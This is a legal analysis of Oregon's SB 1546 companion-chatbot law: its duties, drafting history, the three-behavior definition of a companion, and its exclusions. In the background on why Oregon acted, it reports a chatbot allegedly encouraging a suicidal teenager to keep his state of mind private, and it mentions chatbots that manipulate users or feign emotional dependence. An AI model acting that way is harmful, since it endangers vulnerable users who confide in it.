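# Who counts as an operator and a companion under Oregon SB 1546

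## What SB 1546 requires and what depends on its definitions

Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 (SB 1546) is a state law on companion chatbots, which are programs that keep up a personal conversation with someone over weeks or months, as a friend or romantic partner would. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the "operator" of an "artificial intelligence companion" will have to make clear that users are talking to software, respond when one of them mentions suicide, and take extra care with minors. People injured by a violation can sue. The act defines both quoted terms, and most of the hard questions about who must comply depend on those definitions.

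Replika is a clear example of the kind of product legislators had in mind. Luka, Inc. created it in 2017 and describes it as a personal AI companion that remembers what matters to the user and reaches out over time. Its Apple App Store listing advertises better memory and "proactive check-ins", meaning the program starts conversations as well as responding to them. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that the character can play a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner, and that the paid version lets users set the relationship status to romantic.

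The number of people who use chatbots this way is harder to determine. *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2026), a legislative analyst's summary of the bill, cites an October 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation. Three in four young adults in the United States had used an AI chatbot in the past month, one in four reported using chatbots "as a friend", and one in ten had used one as a romantic partner. Those answers concern chatbots in general, so they don't show how many people were using a product like Replika and how many were confiding in an ordinary assistant.

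### Why Oregon acted

Senator Lisa Reynolds, a Portland Democrat and pediatrician, carried the bill in the Senate. In a public radio interview transcribed in Frost's *Oregon lawmakers among the first to pass protections for kids using chatbots* (2026), she said she had been hearing from patients about manipulative chatbots and had read about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Raine had been frank with ChatGPT about his state of mind, and according to Reynolds the chatbot encouraged him to keep his views private. She discussed the issue with Dwight Holton, who runs the suicide hotline Lines for Life, and he brought forward a bill that California had passed the year before.

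Social media was the other reason. Reynolds told Linares (2026), a reporter for the Oregon Capital Chronicle, that social media companies had passed up chances to keep children safe and that she did not want to wait "till it's too late" with AI. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association asked a Senate committee in early February to imagine a five-year-old's teddy bear that knew the child's name and gave them instructions, according to Willamette Week's *New guardrails for AI companions could be coming to Oregon* (2026).

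The Raine case does not fit neatly under SB 1546 as passed, which covers systems "designed to simulate" a relationship. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and Kristin Bride, a campaigner who appeared on the radio with Reynolds, said that Raine started with homework help before the exchanges turned into an emotional relationship. The most consequential open question in the act is probably whether its definition covers a homework helper that comes to simulate a relationship in this way.

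Industry also influenced the wording. Reynolds said her side, which included Lines for Life and the Transparency Coalition, exchanged many versions with TechNet, a lobby group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. TechNet ended up neutral. Reynolds did not say which words it had asked for.

SB 1546 was introduced on 2 February 2026, according to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026). The Senate passed it 26–1 on 19 February, and the House passed an amended version 52–0 on 4 March. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day, and Governor Tina Kotek signed the bill on 31 March. It became chapter 85 of the 2026 Oregon laws. Gluck (2026), in the Future of Privacy Forum chart *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, counts it as the second chatbot law of 2026, a week behind Washington's, with both following the California act that took effect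 that January.

### What an operator must do

Section 1 of the enrolled act, the final text of the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), contains all the duties. The general notice requirement applies only if a reasonable person would mistake the companion for a human being. The operator must then post a clear and conspicuous notice that the companion's output is artificial.

The suicide and self-harm protocol has no such threshold. An operator may not let Oregon users access a companion without a protocol that uses evidence-based methods to detect suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent and keeps the companion from encouraging either. The protocol must provide users who express such thoughts with a referral to the national 988 crisis line, including contact details and a link. For users the operator identifies as under 25, the companion may offer a youth peer-support line instead.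 If a user keeps expressing such thoughts, the protocol must provide for additional intervention, which the operator must determine from clinical best practices. The operator must also publish the protocol on its website.

An operator has extra duties once it knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that the output is artificial, then repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from passing itself off as human, which for this purpose includes feigning romantic interest or emotional dependence. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images, rewards meant to prolong use, and displays of loneliness or distress when the minor tries to leave.

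Last comes a yearly public report, due by 31 December, giving the number of crisis referrals in the preceding calendar year and the details of the protocol, with no information that identifies anyone. (Read literally, the first report, due at the end of 2027, covers 2026, when no operator yet had a duty to refer anybody.)

Section 2 creates a private right of action for individuals who can show that they lost money or property, or suffered some other real injury, because of a violation. They may sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The court may award attorney fees to a plaintiff who wins. Gluck also lists a private right of action in the California and Washington laws, the nearest models for Oregon's, though Reynolds said in the radio interview under Frost's byline that this right sets Oregon apart from other states.

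These requirements depend on how the act defines "operator" and "companion". The act requires a suicide protocol only for companions, although the House sponsors' press release, the Oregon Legislature's *Legislature Acts on Mounting Concerns Over AI and Youth Mental Health* (2026), refers to "AI chatbot platforms", which could easily be read to include every chatbot in Oregon. For companions, the act requires the notice, the protocol and the report for users of every age. The provider of a chatbot outside the definition has no duties under SB 1546, even when the user is fourteen and in crisis, although other laws may still apply.

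### Which text counts, and who interprets it

The act is not yet in the Oregon Revised Statutes (ORS), the state's codified laws. The 2025 edition omits laws from the 2026 session, and the 2027 edition, which will include the act, goes online in early 2028, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes* (2025). Until then, the safe citation is chapter 85, Oregon Laws 2026, with the enrolled bill's section numbers.

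Those section numbers help identify commentary that describes the bill as introduced, not as passed. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546*, a law firm's alert to clients, tells companies to expect annual reports to the Oregon Health Authority, hourly reminders for minors and a mandatory interruption of any conversation about suicide. All three were in the bill as introduced, but none are in the final act. The alert also cites sections 4 and 6, although the act has only two sections. But it quotes the final definition of a companion almost word for word, so it is a better guide to who is covered than to what they must do. The trade site PYMNTS repeated the outdated duties. A summary by Miller Nash, an Oregon firm, gets the public reports and the three-hour reminders right but still lists interrupting the conversation as a requirement.

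As introduced, the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) let the Health Authority specify by rule the form and contents of the reports it would receive. The version printed after the Senate committee's amendments moved the report to a public website and dropped that power, which had covered only the reports and not the definitions. The enrolled act gives no agency any power to make rules, so no regulator can issue binding rules under it on what a companion is. Miller Nash adds that the act includes no enforcement by the Attorney General. Interpreting the definitions is therefore left to judges in suits by private individuals. No duty applies before 2027, so no court had a violation to rule on as of December 2026.

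Oregon judges have a settled method for reading statutes, part of which is set by statute. ORS 174.010, in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 174* (2023), requires a judge to declare what a law contains, without adding what the legislature left out or omitting what it put in, and to give effect to every provision where possible. Under ORS 174.020, the goal is to carry out the legislature's intention, and a particular provision prevails over a general one when the two conflict.

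In *PGE v. Bureau of Labor and Industries* (1993), the Oregon Supreme Court set out three steps for interpreting a statute. A court looked first at the text and its context. Only if those left the meaning unclear did it turn to legislative history, the record of how the bill was drafted and debated, and only if doubt remained did it use general maxims of interpretation. The legislature loosened this method in 2001, and the court explained the effect of that change in *State v. Gaines* (2009). Text and context still come first and carry the most weight, but a party may now offer legislative history even when the words look clear. The court will consult that history where it seems useful and decide how much weight to give it. If the text can have only one meaning, the court gives no weight to history that suggests another. This is still the law, and *State v. Fernandez* (2025), a criminal appeal,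 applies the same framework.

*Gaines* shows how strictly this can work. A woman in jail verbally refused to go and have her booking photograph taken, and the state charged her with obstructing government by means of "physical interference or obstacle". She did not dispute that she had obstructed it, but the court reversed her conviction because merely failing to obey an order was not one of the means that the statute listed. SB 1546 is similarly structured. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship with a user "by" certain listed behaviors, not every system that ends up in one. A plaintiff who proves the harm that worried Reynolds will still have to prove those behaviors.

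Legislative history will still be useful. The record includes successive drafts, staff summaries, a good deal of written testimony, and letters that Reynolds and Representative April Dobson sent to colleagues before the floor votes. The drafts are likely to be the strongest evidence, since they show which words the legislature removed. The staff summaries are weaker because each carries a notice that the committee has not adopted or endorsed it. Reynolds's radio interview is weaker still on this question, because it is one senator's account and aired on 25 March, after both chambers had finished voting.

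### The order of the questions

For any product, a court would have to decide whether the system is a companion, then whether one of the act's exclusions applies, and then who its operator is. This order follows from the text, because Section 1(1)(a) defines a companion and then lists exclusions for software such as customer service tools, certain video game characters and voice-activated speakers. The later definition of an operator depends on both parts, since an operator is a person that controls a companion or its platform, or makes one available to users in Oregon.

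The definitions look easy to apply to Replika because Luka sells it as a companion, advertises its memory and check-ins, and offers it directly to the public.

A company that builds and controls a chatbot and offers it to teenagers in Oregon is an operator only if the chatbot is a companion, so starting with the definition of "operator" makes the law look broader than it is. Baker Botts start there and suggest that the term could reach a healthcare system with a patient-engagement chatbot, a university with an AI tutor, or a retailer whose support portal follows up on purchases. These businesses do make chatbots available to people, but the law excludes software that operates "solely" for purposes such as patient care services, education or customer support. A tool not designed to simulate a relationship would not even need an exclusion.

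## The test for an artificial intelligence companion

The whole test is one long sentence. In the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* (2026), a companion is a system that runs on at least one of three technologies: artificial intelligence, its generative form, or "algorithms that recognize emotion from input". Its design must aim to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship with a user. That relationship can be platonic, intimate or romantic, or simply "companionship". The sentence ends with the word "by" and three behaviors, which are the means of simulating it:

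1. The system retains information from earlier interactions or sessions, and from the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged.
2. It asks "unprompted or unsolicited questions" that are not direct responses to the user's input and that "suggest or concern emotional topics".
3. It sustains "an ongoing dialog concerning matters that are personal to the user".

The legislature put "and" before the last item, so a system must do all three. A chatbot that remembers the details of a user's divorce and will discuss it at length, but never asks about feelings, is not a companion.

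Law firms' summaries tend to omit part of this test, which makes the law look broader than it is. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* includes the simulated relationship and the memory but leaves out the other two behaviors. Baker Botts quotes the language about simulating a relationship, but then tells companies that a system qualifies if it meets a "three-prong test" that covers only the behaviors.

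### The technology and the relationship

Few cases will depend on which technology a product uses. A product needs only one of the three kinds, and any chatbot that runs on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, uses generative artificial intelligence. The doubtful products are older-style chatbots that pick their replies from a script. SB 1546 does not define artificial intelligence, so a court would have to use the ordinary meaning, which might not cover a scripted program. But if the program picks its replies by spotting words like "sad" or "lonely", it arguably uses an algorithm that recognizes emotion, and the act does not require such an algorithm to be sophisticated.

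The relationship matters much more. "Sustained" rules out a parcel-tracking bot that briefly offers sympathy. "Platonic" is likely to cause more argument. It usually describes a close friendship without sex, which fits the friend and sibling roles that Replika offers. The mentor role is harder to classify. A relationship with a mentor is platonic in the loose sense that it isn't romantic, but few people would describe their relationship with a running coach that way. The narrower sense seems better, because "platonic" is listed with "intimate", "romantic" and "companionship", which all describe closeness.

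### How "one or more" became "and"

The bill as introduced on 2 February had a very different test. It covered software, alone or with hardware, whose outputs could perform "one or more" of four actions. The first was to mimic language or social interaction in a way that could meet some users' social needs. The second was to use a record of past conversations to appear continuous or mimic a social relationship. The third was to adapt to new input while keeping up a human-like personality. The fourth was to generate output that could "affect, control or influence a natural person's behavior" or an environment. Almost any chatbot would have met the fourth, since even a recipe suggestion can influence what someone makes for dinner. Nearly all the limits on the definition would therefore have had to come from the exclusions.

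Senator Reynolds then requested a replacement. The -1 amendment, dated 11 February and printed as the Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill 1546* (2026), dropped the four actions and added the simulated relationship and the current three behaviors, joined with "or". The -2 amendment, which the Oregon Legislature printed under the same title a day later, has the same definition but joins the behaviors with "and".

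The committee voted on both versions within a few hours on 12 February. According to the log of the 8 am session in the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Committee on Early Childhood and Behavioral Health* (2026), it adopted the -1 amendment 5–0 after Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition and Senator Sara Gelser Blouin had spoken. The vice-chair, Dick Anderson, moved to send the bill on but withdrew the motion after a short recess, and the members voted to reconsider the amendment before the morning ended. The log of the 1 pm session, published under the same title, shows that they rescinded the morning's vote and suspended, 4–1, a rule that would have required an hour's posting. FastDemocracy lists the -2 amendment with a time stamp of 12:27, which would explain the suspension. After Dwight Holton of Lines for Life spoke, the committee adopted the -2 amendment 5–0 and sent the bill to the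 full Senate 4–1.

No reason for the new word appears in the amendments, the two logs or the main staff summaries. *SB 1546 -1 Staff Measure Summary* (2026), by the committee's analyst, Hart, lists the terms that the first amendment defined but does not discuss the definitions. Hart's *SB 1546 A Staff Measure Summary* (2026), which covers the version the committee passed, has one line on the amendment's effect, stating that it replaced section 1. The logs record who spoke and how members voted but not what anyone said, so a lawyer looking for an explanation should start with the audio of the two sessions.

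There are at least two plausible explanations for the change from "or" to "and". The first is that "or" was a drafting mistake. The three behaviors closely track a New York law that joins them with "and", and the -2 amendment's other main changes concern the crisis protocol: it names the 988 line, adds a hyperlink and calls for clinical expertise. Holton runs a suicide hotline, so the committee may have reopened the vote to change the protocol and corrected the definition at the same time. The second is that the change came from bargaining. TechNet, the technology lobby group, was exchanging drafts with Reynolds's side, and a narrower definition would have suited its members. A mistake is the simpler explanation, but the written record doesn't show which is right.

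The definition did not change after that. The Senate's version of 16 February, the Oregon Legislature's *A-Engrossed Senate Bill 1546* (2026), uses "and" in the definition. The House's only amendment, in the Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to A-Engrossed Senate Bill 1546* (2026), rewrote the crisis protocol, and Nieubuurt describes its effect the same way. The House version of 27 February, the Oregon Legislature's *B-Engrossed Senate Bill 1546* (2026), has the same definition.

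This history leaves little room to argue that one or two of the behaviors are enough. That reading would require a judge to restore a word that the committee adopted in the morning and removed that afternoon, and under ORS 174.010, judges may not insert what the legislature left out.

Three hypothetical products show how much the wording matters. The first is a romance app whose character remembers the user, talks about their life and sends messages asking how they feel. The second is a journaling bot, sold as a friend to confide in, that remembers every entry and replies with sympathy but never asks a question. The third is a shopping bot that remembers sizes and past orders and suggests shoes to go with a jacket. The table does not account for the exclusions.

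| Product | As introduced ("one or more" of four actions) | -1 amendment (simulated relationship, any one behavior) | Final act (simulated relationship, all three behaviors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Companion. It can do all four. | Companion. | Companion. It has all three. |
| Journaling bot | Companion. It uses past conversations to mimic a friendship. | Companion. It simulates a friendship, and memory alone is enough. | Not a companion. It asks no emotional questions. |
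| Shopping bot | Companion. Its suggestions can influence behavior. | Probably not. It remembers the user but does not simulate a relationship. | Not a companion. It simulates no relationship and asks no emotional questions. |

The "and" in the final test removed the journaling bot from the law's coverage. The law therefore does not require the bot's maker to have a suicide protocol, even though its users may confide in it more than users of a romance app confide in theirs.

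The shopping bot fell outside the definition a step earlier, when the -1 amendment added the simulated relationship. Under the introduced bill, it would probably have needed the exclusion for customer service. If "or" had stayed in the definition, the bot's maker might still have faced an argument that software simulates a relationship merely by remembering a customer, as a friendly shopkeeper would. The final wording makes that argument much weaker, because memory is only one of three things the plaintiff must prove.

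### What Oregon took from New York, and what it changed

The final definition is very close to New York's, although Reynolds traced the bill to California. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) sets out the General Business Law's definition of an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". It then lists the same three behaviors as Oregon's definition, in the same order and joined by "and". The wording comes from a budget-season bill, S3008C, whose text appears in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* dates the law's start to 5 November 2025. Oregon borrowed the language only three months later, so New York courts had little time to interpret it first.

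The wording suggests that Oregon borrowed from New York's law. Both laws refer to "unprompted or unsolicited" questions and an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user, and two drafters are unlikely to have chosen those phrases independently. Hart names New York among several states that had acted on chatbots or AI in behavioral health, but the link in the summary goes to a different New York bill, S8484.

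Oregon changed several parts of New York's test, and a few of the changes could decide cases. The most important change concerns the questions a chatbot asks. In New York they must be "emotion-based" and "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt", while in Oregon they must not be direct responses at all. Suppose a user writes that her dog has died, and the chatbot says it is sorry and asks how she is coping. That question probably goes beyond a direct response, so it would count in New York. In Oregon the operator can argue that the question doesn't count because it responds directly to what she wrote.

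Under New York's law, human relationships include but "shall not be limited to" companionship and intimate, romantic or platonic interactions. Oregon also moved those words into its main definition and dropped the phrase that kept the list open. A simulated tutor or counselor could therefore count in New York as some other human-like relationship, while in Oregon a plaintiff would have to fit it under one of the listed words.

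Oregon also left out most of New York's supporting definitions. New York defines emotional recognition algorithms as artificial intelligence that detects emotional signals in text, audio or video, with examples such as voice analysis and gait analysis. That rules out the simple word-spotting program that might count in Oregon. New York also defines a user as someone who uses the companion "for personal use", while Oregon doesn't define the term. Baker Botts warns about products such as a human resources assistant that asks new hires how they are adjusting. In New York, its maker could argue that an employee talking to it at work isn't a user. An Oregon operator has no such definition to cite and would have to rely on the rest of the companion definition or on an exclusion.

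### "Unprompted", "emotional topics" and "personal to the user"

The act defines none of these phrases, and the first may matter most. In everyday talk about chatbots, a prompt is whatever the user types. On a narrow reading, then, an unprompted question is one that the system sends first, such as an evening message asking whether the user is feeling better, or one that changes the subject. On a broad reading, it is any question the user didn't invite, including the follow-ups that chatbots routinely add to their answers.

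The narrow reading fits the text better, because the question must also not be a direct response to user input, and a follow-up about something the user has just mentioned looks like one. The broad reading has some support too. A message sent without any user input is both unprompted and unsolicited, so the legislature hardly needed both words if it meant only check-ins. The word "direct" must also mean something. If a user asks for help with a résumé and the chatbot asks whether losing the job has been painful, the question has some connection with the request but isn't a direct response to it, so it probably counts. The question to the owner of the dead dog probably doesn't, though a court could decide otherwise.

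The second behavior also requires questions. An emotional statement, such as a character writing "I missed you today," does not meet this requirement, and neither do the instructions from Mitch Prinstein's imagined teddy bear. The bear would not be a companion unless it also asked the child about emotional topics.

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI With Private Right*, a law firm's analysis written before the governor signed the bill, asks whether the test for an emotional topic or a personal matter is "categorical" or "user-driven". Under a categorical test, a court would decide whether a subject, such as applying for a loan or shopping for clothes, counts as emotional or personal. Under a user-driven test, the same loan application might count for one person and not for another, and the firm wonders whether that could depend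 on exclamation points or particular buzzwords in the user's messages.

A categorical test is easier for operators to apply. A company can check before launch whether its chatbot asks about grief or loneliness, but it can't know which customer will be upset about a jacket. The wording gives some support to using a categorical test for the second behavior and a user-specific test for the third, an option Troutman Pepper Locke don't consider. The second behavior refers only to "emotional topics", so it makes more sense to look at the subject. The third concerns matters personal "to the user", which points to a particular person. On this reading, grief is an emotional topic even for a user who is calm, and a hobby can be a personal matter for someone who has built a life around it.

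"Personal" is also ambiguous. It can mean "about this person", which would include a shoe size, or "private or intimate". Under the first meaning, the third behavior would cover almost every conversation with a chatbot that has information about its customer, and would add little to the first behavior. Under ORS 174.010, judges must give effect to every provision where possible, so "private or intimate" is the safer guess.

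The behaviors count only as ways of simulating a relationship, because the word "by" ties them to it. This weakens Troutman Pepper Locke's analysis, which takes the behaviors one at a time and concludes that a retailer's chatbot might arguably meet each of them. A lender's chatbot that remembers an applicant and asks whether she is worried about the repayments has asked about something emotional, but that alone doesn't simulate a friendship. The same check applies to Baker Botts's examples, which are a patient portal that began by booking appointments and now asks about wellness, and a financial planning bot that asks about life goals from one session to the next. The firm warns that each could acquire all three behaviors through vendor updates that nobody at the company approved, but even then it might still not simulate a relationship.

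The firms' caution makes sense as advice to clients. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that a plaintiff may need only a claim that survives an early motion to dismiss, because settling can then cost the defendant less than winning. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* also finds that Oregon and Washington both struggle to clearly distinguish a companion from a customer service bot.

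### What the maker designed, or what the system does

The same sentence refers to both design and behavior, and commentators have stressed different halves of it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* calls Oregon's definition "behavior-based" and says that a system must "actually exhibit" the listed behaviors. It contrasts this with the capability-based definitions in California and Washington, which depend on what a system can do. It adds that tools "not designed or marketed" as companions could still fall under the law if they behave like companions. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) uses similar language, describing most of the twelve laws as limited to bots that "exhibit anthropomorphic features" and sustain relationships.

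The competing reading relies on the word "designed". On this view, a court should ask what the maker built the system to do, so a chatbot that forms a friendship nobody planned is not a companion. Lawyers writing about New York's law tend to read it this way. Fenwick describes it as covering systems "marketed as" companions, and Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws* treats a product as likely to count if it is "built to form" an emotionally engaging relationship. These are short summaries of another state's law, so they carry little weight in Oregon. Fenwick's phrase also goes further than the statute, which mentions marketing only in an exclusion.

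The text of SB 1546 favors a test based on what a product is designed to do over one based on how it behaves. An operator may not give users access to a companion unless the operator already has a suicide protocol, so it has to know whether its product is a companion before anyone in Oregon uses it. A strict behavior test would make that impossible, because even Replika has no earlier sessions to remember when it first talks with a new user. The wording of the exclusions also supports a design test. They refer to software that "operates" solely for certain purposes and a device that "functions as" a speaker, while the definition says "designed", and a court would normally assume that the legislature chose the different word deliberately.

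There is a good argument against counting only the maker's purpose, because a company could then sell a chatbot that behaves exactly like a girlfriend and avoid the law by stating in its terms of service that it is for entertainment. The three behaviors are also things a system does, and the Future of Privacy Forum is right that mere ability isn't enough. But a court doesn't have to take the maker's word for its purpose. "Designed" can describe how a thing is built as well as what someone had in mind, so a judge can look at features such as a memory that stores the names of a user's children, a scheduler that sends messages at bedtime, or written instructions telling the model to act as a devoted partner. A judge could also use chat logs to help determine what the design was.

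Only a combined reading therefore uses all the words. Under that reading, the maker must have designed the system to simulate a relationship, and the design must work through the three behaviors. For most products, this gives the same answer as the behavior reading. The answers differ for chatbots, mainly ChatGPT and similar assistants, that were built for another purpose but form relationships anyway.

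Oregon's rewording also creates a grammatical problem. New York's definition describes a system using various technologies "designed to simulate" a relationship, while Oregon's describes a system "that uses" those technologies "and that are designed to simulate" one. The verb "are" doesn't agree with the singular "system". The nearest plural is "algorithms", so the sentence, read literally, could require the algorithms, or all the listed technologies together, to be designed to simulate a relationship.

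Both literal readings lead to odd results. If only the emotion-recognizing algorithms need the design, then any system that uses artificial intelligence is a companion, even a spam filter, and the three behaviors would almost never matter. If all the technologies need it, the test applies to the underlying model as well as the app. A romance app could then avoid the definition by running on a general-purpose model, since nobody designed that model for romance. A court will probably replace "are" with "is", as Baker Botts did in brackets when quoting the sentence. The design requirement then applies to the system, which fits the opening words of the definition, that a companion "means a system". The mistake was already in the -1 amendment and stayed in every later version.

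### Switching off one behavior

Suppose the maker of a romance app removes its check-ins in December 2026. From January, the character still remembers the user and discusses any topic at any length, but it no longer asks about feelings. Does the law still cover the app?

The case for yes is strong. The legislature required all three behaviors after considering a version that required only one, and *State v. Gaines* supports reading such a list strictly. The change also matters to users, because a character that never asks how they are gives them one less reason to come back.

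A plaintiff would answer that the user is in the same relationship as before, with the same risks, and that the legislature can't have meant to give up the protocol in exchange for one deleted feature. This argument about purpose is sympathetic, but the test joins its three criteria with "and", so a system must meet all of them. The plaintiff's better argument is that the behavior may not really be off. Language models often produce questions, and an instruction not to ask about feelings will reduce such questions but can't guarantee that there are none. A plaintiff with a log in which the character suddenly asks, "Are you lonely tonight?" can argue that the system still meets all three criteria.

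How much that log matters depends on whether the law tests a system's design or its behavior. On the design reading, a maker that honestly tried to remove the questions has a good defense, because an occasional slip doesn't change what it built. A few slips might be enough to make the system a companion on the behavior reading. But the design reading is stricter when the maker leaves check-ins in the product and lets users turn them off. A user who does so is still talking to a system designed to ask, so the law still covers the app. On the behavior reading, the operator could argue that the app is no longer a companion for that user. The design reading seems right about the switch too, since the operator needs a protocol before it knows which settings anyone will choose.

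Of the three behaviors, the questions are the easiest for a maker to remove. An app that stopped discussing personal matters would have little left to sell. Removing memory would spoil the product for most users, and it might not work, because the first behavior covers information from "prior interactions or user sessions". If an earlier message in the same conversation counts as a prior interaction, almost every chatbot has some memory, though the requirement of a "sustained" relationship suggests that it doesn't count. How much the product would lose without the questions depends on what "unprompted" means. If the word is read narrowly, the maker only has to stop the character from writing first or changing the subject to feelings, but if it is read broadly, the maker has to stop most of the follow-up questions that make the character seem to care.

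New York's legislators have since drafted a list that avoids this weakness, because a company that drops the unprompted emotional questions still has to deal with the other items. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* gives these questions as one of several examples, introduced by the word "including", of how a chatbot simulates a relationship. Others are suggesting that it is human and flattering the user at the expense of safety. A later version bars such features for users under 18. Fox Rothschild described that version as having passed both houses and heading to the governor.

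## Software and devices the law excludes

SB 1546 excludes three kinds of product from its definition of a companion: software that operates solely for certain practical purposes, software in some video games, and stand-alone voice devices such as smart speakers. An exclusion removes every duty in the act, including the suicide protocol, for a product that would otherwise count as a companion.

The bill as introduced had a broad, California-style definition of a companion and three exclusions that closely followed California's. When the Senate committee replaced that definition with one based on New York's, it kept the exclusions and changed two of them. The exclusions removed much more from the original definition than they do from the final one, and several of the puzzles below come from that mismatch.

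The table compares Oregon's exclusions with those of California, Washington and New York, the three states whose laws are closest. The California and Washington entries are based on Gluck's chart, and the New York entries are based on the New York State Senate's text of the law. "No" means the state has no specific exclusion for that subject.

| Subject | Oregon | California | Washington | New York |
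|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Software that operates solely for it | Bots used only for it | Bots used only for it, if they do not sustain a relationship and generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses | Systems that a business uses solely for it |
| Care of patients or residents | Yes, in a facility | No | No | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Only narrow, curriculum-aligned tools without open-ended companionship | No |
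| Financial services | Yes | No | No | No |
| Video games | Yes, if the software keeps to the game | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, on similar terms, including gaming systems and applications | No |
| Voice devices | Yes, even if the device simulates a relationship | Only if the device does not sustain a relationship or generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses | Same as California | No |

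### Software that operates "solely" for a practical purpose

The first exclusion originally listed six purposes: customer service, business operations, productivity, information analysis, internal research and technical assistance. The -1 amendment of 11 February, printed by the Oregon Legislature, changed "customer service" to "customer service or support" and added three items: "assisting or supporting patient or resident care services in a facility", "education", and "financial services or education". The additions seem to respond to concerns in particular industries, but Hart's summary of the amended bill doesn't explain them.

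Under the exclusion's final clause, the software's ability to use natural language makes no difference. A bank's chatbot therefore doesn't lose the exclusion by being good at conversation. But the clause mentions only language, so it doesn't settle whether the chatbot stays excluded when the conversation turns to the customer's loneliness.

The list includes "education" twice. Most likely, "financial" describes both nouns in "financial services or education", so the second mention means financial education, such as a credit union's lessons on budgeting. This reading gives the repetition some meaning, as ORS 174.010 requires where possible, but not much, because financial education is already a kind of education. The repetition could also be a mistake left over from merging two lists.

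Both explanations lead to the same result for nearly every product. The repetition would matter only if a court tried to give each mention a separate meaning and limited the first to teaching by schools and colleges. A language-learning app for adults could then lose the exclusion. Nothing in Oregon's text supports that limit. Washington's law, by contrast, excludes educational tools only in "school or instructional settings", and only if their sole design purpose is to support specific learning objectives.

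"Business operations" in the Oregon act probably means the running of a business, not the product it sells. Luka's business is selling companionship, and if a company's product counted as its operations, the act would cover no commercial companions. California's version refers to "a business' operational purposes", which also suggests the narrower reading.

### Whether emotional questions defeat the exclusion

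"Solely" is the hardest word in this exclusion to interpret. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke asks whether a plaintiff could get past an early motion to dismiss by arguing that a customer service chatbot no longer operates "solely" for customer service if it remembers people across sessions and brings up emotional topics.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. "Solely" is a strict word, and Oregon could have chosen a looser one, as New York did when it excluded systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency or for research or technical assistance. Oregon's exclusion also covers software that "operates" for a listed purpose, so a retailer can't rely only on what it meant the bot to do. If a retailer's bot spends ten minutes asking a widow how she is sleeping, it is hard to describe it as operating solely for customer service.

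The contrary reading is that "solely" limits the software's purpose, not its tone or topics. A shop assistant who remembers regular customers and asks after their children is still providing customer service. The structure of the act also supports the retailer's position. Software needs the exclusion only if it already shows all three behaviors. If those behaviors defeated the exclusion, the exclusion could never help software that needed it, and judges are supposed to give every provision some effect.

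That last argument is good, but the drafting history weakens it. The exclusion had a substantial effect in the introduced bill, which had a much broader definition. It may have stayed in the bill after the definition changed just because nobody saw a reason to remove it, or because it reassured businesses. A court could accept that an inherited provision now has very little effect.

A reading between these two seems better. The exclusion refers to "the purpose" of the software's operation, so a court can ask what the emotional questions are for. A lender's chatbot that asks whether a borrower is worried about her repayments, and then offers her a longer term, is providing a financial service. If it asks whether she is lonely and offers only more conversation, it has acquired a second purpose. This reading still excludes some software that would otherwise meet the test, and it gives "solely"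 its ordinary meaning.

Washington's exclusion for customer service and similar bots applies only if the bot does not keep up a relationship from one conversation to the next "and generate outputs that are likely to elicit emotional responses", according to Gluck's chart. Even this wording is ambiguous, because a bot that did only one of the two might still be excluded. Oregon's introduced bill contained such a condition for voice devices, but the legislature wrote none for software, so a plaintiff there has to rely entirely on the word "solely".

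"Solely" also raises a smaller question about software with two purposes from the list. A hospital chatbot that books appointments and explains how to take a medicine provides customer service and supports patient care, so strictly speaking neither is its sole purpose. A court would be more likely to treat the list as a whole and ask whether the software has any purpose outside it. Otherwise the exclusion would not cover many ordinary business tools, because they rarely do just one thing.

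### The hospital, the university and the retailer

Baker Botts notes that the law doesn't cover basic customer service bots, but it doesn't examine whether the exclusions apply to its examples of a hospital chatbot, a university tutoring companion and a retail support portal.

Whether the exclusion covers a hospital's chatbot depends on where the patient is. A chatbot on a bedside tablet that explains the day's treatment supports patient care in a facility. But much patient engagement happens after discharge, when the chatbot messages someone recovering at home. If "in a facility" describes where the care takes place, that part of the exclusion doesn't cover those messages. If it only identifies the kind of provider, it does. The first reading is more natural because the phrase comes straight after "services". The hospital could still call appointment reminders customer service, but that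 term poorly describes questions about a patient's mood.

Even without the exclusion, the hospital's chatbot is unlikely to be a companion. It may remember the patient, discuss her recovery, and ask unprompted whether she has been feeling low since the operation, but few people would call this a friendship because it resembles a nurse's follow-up call.

A nursing home is a harder case, and the word "resident" suggests the drafters had such homes in mind. Suppose a home gives its residents a chatbot meant only to keep them company, which remembers their families and asks each morning whether they feel lonely. This product meets the test for a companion. The home can argue that relieving loneliness is part of caring for residents, so the exclusion applies and the act requires no suicide protocol. But the software must assist or support "care services", and a chatbot that replaces a visitor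 arguably does neither. The text could support either reading. If the same product went to an 85-year-old living in her own house, no one could make the home's argument, because no facility would be involved.

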